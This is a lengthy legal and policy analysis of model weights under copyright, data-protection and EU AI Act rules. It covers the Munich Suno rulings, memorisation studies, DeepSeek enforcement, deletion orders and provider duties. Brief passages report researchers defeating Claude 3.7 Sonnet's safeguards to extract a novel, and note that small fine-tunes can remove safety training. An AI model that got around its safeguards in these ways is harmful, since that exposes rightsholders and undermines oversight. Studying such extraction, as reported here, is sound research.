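EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find information such as patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training set, as a Hamburg appeals court had held in December 2025. But it held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished weights, because they are not used for further analysis. The judges added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation,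 the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, this would require a licence for most of what a language model learns from, and no German appeals court has endorsed it.

Suno's defence also failed because the exception applies only to works that the developer accessed lawfully. YouTube hides the real address of each recording behind a code that changes frequently, and Suno had got around it to download the songs. An open developer that builds a dataset by ripping recordings from YouTube would have the same problem, even if its model memorised nothing. The judges had two reasons to reject the defence, so they did not need to decide whether GEMA had opted out in the right form.

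GEMA also sued over the training itself, which took place in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring its claims against one infringer before a single court, and the judges held that this includes claims over copying abroad. An individual songwriter could not use this statute. US law governs copying in the US, so Suno pleaded fair use and cited the rulings for Anthropic and Meta. GEMA replied that Suno's model produced copies that competed with the originals, which distinguishes the case from Meta's.

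The court banned Suno from copying the six works in the US for training, which required it to reject the fair use defence. It awarded no damages for the copying in the US. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, but the judges acknowledged that a state may enforce its judgments abroad only with the other state's consent.

The orders for Germany are easier to enforce. In Germany, Suno must not store the works in a model, as it did with versions 3.5 and 4, or offer them to the public through such a model. In practice it has to withdraw those versions from Germany, remove the songs or buy a licence. Suno told the court in April 2026 that it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The judges disregarded this because it came too late, and said only a binding promise backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition.

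Suno can comply by replacing its model. When it signed a licensing deal with Warner Music in November 2025, it had already announced that it would move to new models trained under licence. If it had published the weights of version 4, the order would not have bound people who held copies.

Neither Munich judgment was final when the court issued it, and either company could appeal. The EU's top court may also narrow or confirm the reasoning, since much of it rests on EU directives. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That opinion does not bind the court, and liability for an answer is a separate question from whether the weights are a copy.

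### Measuring what a model has memorised

Researchers can test an open-weight model more precisely than GEMA could test Suno. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so they don't need to generate text hundreds of times and count the matches.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of books from the Books3 dataset. The study took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half word for word. The threshold for memorisation was 50%. This is a demanding test, because a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, fifty times in a row. A model that gave each correct token a 50% probability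 would reproduce the second half about once in a quadrillion attempts.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. Llama 1 65B, a model of similar size from 2023, had memorised 4.4% of it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. In a later version of the paper, however, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the whole Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim.

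Hosted models memorise books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after defeating its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. These figures measure recovered text, so they are not comparable with the 42% for Llama.

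Memorisation is selective because a model has limited capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 32 gigabytes, slightly less than the compressed Books3 file. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text, which even after good compression would be several hundred times larger than that capacity. Suno was therefore probably right that its model could not hold most of its training data, but a model with the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B can still hold many complete books.

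Which books a model memorises depends largely on repetition. A famous novel appears in many copies and long quotations across the web, and each repetition during training makes the model better at predicting the next word. An obscure novel may appear once. Larger models memorise more, and removing duplicate training text reduces memorisation. Meta had also trained Llama 1 on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not show that the model memorised it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about ten times as much text, which may have included more copies of popular books, but it has not published enough detail to establish what caused the memorisation.

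Image models show the same pattern. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data. They found 94 near copies, or about 0.03% of the images they had targeted. A photo agency would struggle to prove from this that the weights contain its catalogue, which may help explain why Getty did not try, though someone whose picture was among the 94 would have a better case.

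Under the Munich court's reasoning, an open model could be an unlawful copy of a novel even if another of the same size is not, and the person downloading it usually cannot tell. Developers can test for memorisation before release and reduce the legal risk by removing duplicates from the training data or licensing the works most likely to be memorised. Most private downloads are of small models, which have less capacity to memorise.

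### A private person with the file

Both countries treat private use more gently than business use, but the protection depends on why the law regards the file as unlawful.

| What the person does | UK, under the High Court's ruling | UK, if Getty wins its appeal | Germany, if the weights contain a protected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the model for private use | No infringement | Section 22 exempts imports for "private and domestic use" | A copy, which the private-copying rule may excuse |
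| Keeps the file | No infringement | Section 23 covers possession only "in the course of a business" | The rightsholder can demand the destruction of an unlawfully made copy |
| Uploads it for others | No infringement | An infringement if it is extensive enough to harm the rightsholder and the person has reason to believe the file is an infringing copy | An infringement, because the private-copying rule does not allow public distribution |

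The UK Act defines business to include a trade or profession, so a freelance illustrator could be liable for keeping a copy of Stable Diffusion for client work, while a hobbyist would not be liable just for keeping one. But a hobbyist who publishes a popular fine-tuned version is at risk, even without charging for it, because thousands of downloads might harm Getty in a way that lending a copy to a friend hardly would.

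These exemptions protect a private person only against secondary infringement. If a British claimant proved that the weights contained its work, as GEMA did in Germany, it would not need section 27, because downloading the file would be ordinary copying under section 17, where neither private use nor ignorance is a defence to infringement. The government introduced a narrow private-copying exception in 2014, but the High Court quashed it the following year. British hobbyists therefore face more legal risk from a case about memorisation than from Getty's appeal.

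Germany's general private-copying rule, section 53 of its copyright act, lets individuals make single copies for private, non-commercial use unless the source is obviously unlawful. A popular model on a well-known hub is probably not obviously unlawful while the Munich judgments are open to appeal and the High Court has ruled for Stability, though that argument would weaken if a final judgment named the particular model. Copying substantially the whole of a book generally needs permission even for private use. This limit could matter for someone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B in Germany, because the download alone may copy most of a Harry Potter novel.

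Rightsholders are unlikely to start with private individuals. Legal 500 notes that suing every user would be impractical. German law firms have, however, sent large numbers of warning letters to private file-sharers they traced through BitTorrent, and they could trace people who share weights there in the same way. Downloads from a hub are harder to trace. Pursuing a private person also brings in little money, because German law limits the legal fees a firm can recover for a first warning.

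A hub such as Hugging Face is an easier target. The Munich court refused to treat Suno like a hosting platform, because Suno had chosen the training data and determined what the model learned. A hub stores other people's files, so it has a better claim to the EU's liability exemption for hosts, but it can lose the exemption by leaving a file up after learning that it is unlawful. A rightsholder with a judgment like GEMA's could therefore ask the hub to remove the model. Quantised versions would probably still contain the work, but heavily fine-tuned or merged versions might not, so someone would have to test each one.

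## DeepSeek, data-protection blocks and orders to delete a model

Data-protection law protects the people whom information describes, unlike copyright, which protects authors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including collecting and storing it. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is called the controller and needs a legal ground for that use. National authorities can fine a controller or order it to stop using the data or erase it.

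DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. People could use it through DeepSeek's website and phone app, which sent their questions to servers in China, or download the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 derivatives, which had been downloaded 2.5 million times in total. Regulators have dealt almost entirely with the website and the app.

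### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask how it handled personal data. The authority's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records the company's reply that it had not entered the Italian market, had withdrawn its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website, and concluded that the GDPR did apply. It also found that DeepSeek stored users' data in China without the required safeguards, published its privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU.

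The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service", with immediate effect. Violating the order can lead to fines and a criminal penalty. The order does not mention the weights. Someone in Italy who runs R1 on a home computer sends DeepSeek no data, so DeepSeek is not doing any processing that the order could stop. According to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters, Italy's competition authority later closed a separate case after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments about warning users of false answers, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having no plans for Italy.

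South Korea got a clearer result. Engadget's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek AI over privacy concerns* reports that DeepSeek agreed to withdraw its app from the country's stores on 15 February 2025 while it worked with the privacy regulator, which had found it sending Korean users' data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. About 1.2 million people in the country had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January. TRT World's *DeepSeek faces global heat as South Korea pauses app download* reports that the suspension did not affect people who already had the app, and that officials could only advise them to delete it or avoid entering personal information. Downloads resumed at the end of April with a new privacy notice that let Koreans refuse some transfers of their data abroad. The regulator had leverage because DeepSeek wanted Korean customers and could change its service.

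The Berlin data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the commissioner decided against a fine because she could not enforce one in China. Instead, she notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

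A DSA notice requires a platform to review the content and decide what to do, but it does not order removal. Apple and Google both refused to block the app, according to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a German news report from 2026. The commissioner planned to use the platforms' complaint procedure and then an independent dispute body, whose decisions bind neither side. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach makes app stores judge complicated data-protection disputes and could make an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. The refusals support the first objection. While a store can recognise a pirated film fairly easily, deciding whether a transfer to China is lawful takes a legal investigation.

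### Bans on official devices

Governments also restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Australia banned it from all government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan barred government departments from using the service. In July 2025, the Czech Republic banned its public administration from using any DeepSeek service. The Dutch government also stopped civil servants from using the app. In the US, the Pentagon's network agency began blocking access on 28 January 2025, and NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it on government devices.

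The Department of Homeland Security went further in an order published on 20 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording covers the model's weights, so an American supplier that downloads R1, adapts it and runs it on its own servers may have to replace it to keep a civilian agency as a customer. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the order as covering products developed with DeepSeek, which, read broadly, could include software that programmers wrote with its help.

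Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service, which uses servers in China, collects account details and receives prompts that might reveal government business. These reasons don't apply when an American company runs the model itself. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in the iPhone app. Better evidence of a risk in the weights comes from CrowdStrike, a security company, which reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet.

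TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products* notes that the US order does not cover privately owned computers or personal installations. American companies had also started offering the model themselves. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order, and Amazon did so a day later.

### When a model contains personal data

If the weights contain personal data, the GDPR could apply to the file as well as to the app. The Irish authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, and the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities must take the utmost account of the opinion when they decide cases.

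The Board concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that imitates a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous, because its purpose is to produce information about that person.

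This test is harder to pass for open-weight models. The Board distinguishes a model that only employees can use from a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods. A filter on a hosted service can block a private address before a user sees it, but the Board notes that output measures may do nothing against extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Developers can improve their chances of passing by excluding sources full of personal details, or by using differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. They also have to document these measures, because an authority that cannot confirm they worked may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

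Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships. The Board disagrees on the grounds that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. The Munich court later made a similar point when it compared a song in a model's weights to an MP3 file. The experiments on memorised books support the Board for material that appears often in the training data. Someone whose name appeared once on an obscure page is probably at little risk. But a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant for every individual, so a few well-known people whose details are easy to extract could be enough for it to fail the test.

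A company that deploys someone else's model must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The Board expects it to consider where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement, and to look more closely when the use is riskier. A German company that downloads R1 would come across the Italian and Berlin findings, but these concern how the service treats its users and contain little about the training. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so the company could not check much else.

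If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect later users. The GDPR still applies to new personal data, such as what customers type into the model.

When an authority finds a breach, it can order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate to the harm, the seriousness of the breach and the cost. The authority may also consider whether retraining would be enough, so on paper, deleting a model is a last resort.

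### Models that US companies had to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has more experience ordering companies to delete models. Under this remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, a company that trained a model on data it obtained or used unlawfully has to delete both the model and the data.

Everalbum ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop a product for businesses. Under the settlement it had to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of the faces of people who had not consented, and any model it had developed with users' photos. It paid no fine. The company, by then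 called Paravision, said it had already switched in 2020 to a model that used no Ever data, so the order may have had little effect on the company.

In 2022 the FTC acted against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a diet app aimed at children as young as eight. Federal law requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13. The FTC said hundreds of users had claimed to be older when they signed up, then changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their access. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data it had collected illegally and any algorithm derived from it.

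The 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, came closest to addressing the problem of copies. The chain had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores, and the system often flagged the wrong people. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. It also agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

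All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force a company to delete a model. Verification rested mainly on what the companies told the government. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC published no technical audit of the deletions, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept a copy or used the old model to train a new one. Open weights make derived models easier to detect, since researchers can compare two published models for signs that one derives from the other, but detecting a derived model does not remove it.

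### Newspapers that want models destroyed

Copyright plaintiffs have started asking for the same remedy. On 8 October 2026, USA Today's owner and affiliated companies, which publish 19 titles, sued OpenAI for more than $250 million and asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets containing their work, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026). The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries* reports that nine regional newspapers had already made a similar request. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, required the company to destroy only the pirated files and copies of them.

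US copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, but does not require it to. The newspapers would first have to defeat OpenAI's fair use defence, which Judge Stein is still considering in the earlier cases. They would then have to show that a model is an infringing copy, or something else the law lets a court destroy. Even then, a judge might award damages rather than shut down a service that many people use. The request for destruction may help the newspapers most in negotiations, because even a small chance of losing a model could make OpenAI pay more for a licence.

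A destruction order could not recall every copy of at least one model in dispute, GPT-2, because OpenAI published its weights in 2019 and people have had seven years to download them. The publishers say that more than 160,000 entries from their sites appear in WebText, the dataset OpenAI built to train GPT-2. Infobae's *USA Today demandó a OpenAI por usar sus artículos sin permiso* (2026) adds that they count 122 million text fragments in a 2019 version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

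### Deleting a model that thousands of people hold

If a European authority found that R1's weights contained personal data that DeepSeek had processed unlawfully, and ordered DeepSeek to erase them, the company could delete its own files and its Hugging Face page. The GDPR would also require it to notify everyone it had disclosed the data to, unless that proved impossible or took disproportionate effort. Rite Aid could notify third parties because it knew who they were, but DeepSeek has no list of the people who downloaded R1. DeepSeek has also already disputed that the GDPR applies to it.

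The authority could send the hub a notice under the DSA, as Berlin did with the app stores, but it would need a different argument, because a weights file does not send anyone's data to China. Removing DeepSeek's page would leave the copies and quantised versions in other accounts. Distilled models are harder to classify because DeepSeek made them by training six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and they may contain almost nothing of R1's pretraining data. These are the versions that most hobbyists can run, since the full model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

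The GDPR does not apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under its preamble, the activity must have no connection with professional or commercial work. The exemption does not cover those who provide the means for such activity, so a hub or developer cannot rely on its users' exemption. The EU's top court reads the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a web page, because an indefinite number of people could read them. In 2014 it held that a home security camera that also filmed the street fell outside the exemption.

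These rulings suggest the following results if R1's weights did contain personal data.

| Who has the model | Does the GDPR apply? | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes for its service in the EU; open to argument for training in China | Order erasure, with little chance of enforcing it in China |
| An EU company running the model for customers | Yes | Order the company to stop using the model or erase it |
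| A freelancer using it for paid work | Yes, because the work is professional | The same, if the authority learned of it |
| A hobbyist using it at home for private purposes | No | Nothing under the GDPR |
| A hobbyist publishing a derivative | Probably, because anyone can download it | Order its removal, or notify the hub |

So the hobbyist's copy is outside data-protection law as well as hard to find. An authority might argue that a model containing data about millions of strangers is too large an intrusion to be a household matter, as the camera filming the street was. But the camera collected new information about passers-by, and someone who downloads a model and asks it for recipes does not.

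### Whether deletion deters the next release

Supporters of deletion orders can reply that an order can be useful without reaching every copy. A developer might treat a fine as a business expense, but losing a model means losing the money spent on training it. This threat is strongest against a company that earns money from the model through a hosted service. It is weaker when the weights are public, because competitors can continue to sell access to copies while the developer has to stop. The threat also depends on the developer having assets or customers that the authority can reach.

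Meta has both in Europe, and its conduct is some evidence for deterrence. In June 2024 it paused plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after a request from the Irish authority. It began training on them in May 2025, after improving its notices to users and making it easier to object. In between, it complained of unpredictable European regulation and released its Llama 3.2 image-reading models under a licence that excluded people and companies in the EU. No authority had ordered Meta to delete a model. Europeans could still get the files from people who had re-uploaded them, but without a licence to use them.

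Under the Board's opinion, a developer can reduce the risk of a deletion order in two ways. It can remove personal details from the training data and test the model for leaks before publishing it, which would protect people even after the weights spread. Or it can keep the weights private, in which case an authority may accept less testing and the developer can still filter the model's output.

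## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules written for general-purpose models, whereas courts and regulators have had to work out how older copyright and data-protection law applies to them. The Act's rules bind a model's provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or pays someone else to, and places it on the EU market under their own name. They apply whether the provider sells the model or gives it away, and wherever the provider is based, so they also cover Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

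The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a written description. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

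The European Commission allows exceptions to its compute threshold. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10²⁴ operations if it can only transcribe speech, but they do cover unusually capable models below the threshold. Many of the small models that hobbyists run are probably below the threshold and not covered.

### What a provider has to do

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build products on the model the information they need. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative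 there.

The summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The provider describes its public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and explains how it handled opt-outs and removed illegal content. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the provider must also list the websites that supplied the most data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, rightsholders can use this information to judge whether a developer met the conditions for lawful data mining. The summary doesn't list individual works, so a novelist could learn that a developer had used a dataset like Books3 but would have to look elsewhere for the titles in it.

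Article 55 sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, which might cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. Providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. The Commission counts theft of the weights as a serious incident. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less to protect, but must still guard them until it finishes testing.

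The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a hundred times the one for general-purpose models and a tenth of the one in California's law on frontier developers. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may know this before training starts, because companies reserve computing capacity in advance. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

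### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, and may reduce a signatory's fine for following it. A provider that doesn't sign still has all the duties, but must show in some other way how it meets them, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

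Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to account for its copyright policy and documentation separately. Meta has not signed. Before Google signed, its parent company, Alphabet, had joined Meta in calling the Code unworkable, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

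### Who qualifies for the open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of some open models from some of its obligations. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions, and many models described as open source fail at least one.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their versions on the same terms. It doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences set this threshold at 700 million monthly users, so Llama doesn't qualify. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which does qualify. A developer may forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

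The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Making the model free for academic use but paid for commercial use counts as charging, as does offering it only on a website that carries advertisements. Optional paid support is allowed. The Commission also treats a demand for personal data as payment unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A developer could therefore lose the exemption if its download page collects names and email addresses for marketing.

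The developer must also publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so the legal test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
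| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption exists because anyone can inspect a published model, so its developer has less need to describe it to regulators and customers. But the weights reveal little about what the developer trained on or whether it respected opt-outs, so the copyright policy and training-data summary remain compulsory. Publishing the weights also does nothing to reduce systemic risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, because developers can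 apply few safeguards after release.

### When a hobbyist becomes a provider

A hobbyist who downloads a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁰ adds 0.001% to the original training compute. On a home graphics card that sustained 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, the fine-tuning would take about five and a half weeks.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 33,000 times what the hobbyist used and would take the same graphics card about 3,500 years. The hobbyist is therefore not a provider and has no duties under Article 53 or 55, even if the fine-tuned model becomes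 popular.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. A hobbyist who can't estimate it should instead compare the compute used for fine-tuning with a third of the relevant threshold. That third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Even the lower figure is more than 300 times what this hobbyist used. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also take on the Article 55 duties for the new version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

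Compute is a poor measure of danger, because a few training examples can undo a model's safety training with far less compute than the one-third test requires. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications as substantial or insubstantial and to count jailbreaking, which defeats a model's safeguards, as substantial. Someone who removed the safeguards and published the result could then become a provider. The Commission might reach the same result under its own rule, because the one-third figure is only a guide and removing safeguards can increase systemic risk. But a test based on effects would require thousands of uploaders to evaluate their models, which most lack the skill and money to do, whereas anyone can do the arithmetic for the compute test.

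Merging two models takes almost no compute and can be done in an afternoon on a home computer. But when the Commission estimates a merged model's cumulative training compute, it includes the compute used to train the original models. Two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would add up to more than 10²⁵. It is unclear whether this could make the person who merged them the provider of a systemic-risk model. In distillation, by contrast, the compute used to train the model that supplies the answers need not count, so R1's compute doesn't count towards the small models that DeepSeek trained on its answers.

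### Personal and non-commercial use

The Act also places some duties on deployers, who use AI systems without having developed them. For example, a company that publishes a deepfake must label it. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities are exempt, so someone who runs an open-weight model at home to write stories or sort photographs has no duties as a deployer.

The exemption could be abused. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, told Soares that it might provide an easy defence. He cited a German case under a different law, in which three people faced criminal charges for putting videos from the sanctioned broadcaster Russia Today on a free website. The court did not accept that earning nothing exempted them from the rules.

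The exemption also does not protect a person who publishes a model, because it covers users and not providers. A hobbyist who trains a new model from scratch and uploads it would instead rely on the rule that a provider places a model on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a model for free can count as commercial, but the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission also applies here, does not normally treat occasional supplies by hobbyists that way. A student who uploads an experiment is therefore probably outside the rules, while a freelancer who regularly publishes models to attract clients may be inside them. The question matters only for models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, which few private people can afford.

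### What developers have published

Small developers were the first to publish proper training summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents against 242 questions, such as whether the provider gave its name and contact details, and gave more weight to those they thought important. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result.

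| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93%, A | 97%, A+ |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83%, B+ | 86%, B+ |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87%, B+ | 95%, A |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88%, B+ | 71%, C+ |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33%, D | 25%, F |

Apertus is the Swiss public model mentioned earlier, and SpeakLeash is an open collaboration that adapted a Mistral model to Polish. Microsoft never labelled its document as the summary the Act requires, so it may have meant the document for another purpose. Microsoft's only answer to a question about its data sources was that it follows the law on personal information.

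The scores measure how well each provider filled in the form, and nobody checked the answers against the training data. Providers with simple data also have an easier task. Bria, for instance, trains only on licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. But three open projects produced good summaries, which is strong evidence that the task is manageable. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to manage it too, and suggests that they were taking advantage of the year before enforcement began.

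Some of the missing summaries may not have been legally required yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a company could argue that a 2026 version is an update of a 2024 model and has the same deadline. This argument fails for models that the company pretrained from scratch.

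Elsewhere on Hugging Face, few repositories mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected more than 4.2 million repository cards, the description pages for models, datasets and demonstration apps, in September 2026. Of these, 1,394, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of those contained a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to users, with little about how anyone had complied. One owner claimed that a model was exempt because its compute was below 10²³ operations, wrongly presenting the Commission's guide figure as a threshold in the Act.

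The low count is weak evidence of lawbreaking, because most uploaders are not providers of general-purpose models and companies may publish their documents elsewhere. The study found one company that acted because of the rules. Stability AI deprecated Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to tidy up its model range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Both models date from 2022, so the company had until August 2027 to comply.

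### The first requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, but sources differ on the date. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is better placed to know, because his law firm represents providers before the AI Office. The confusion probably arose because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

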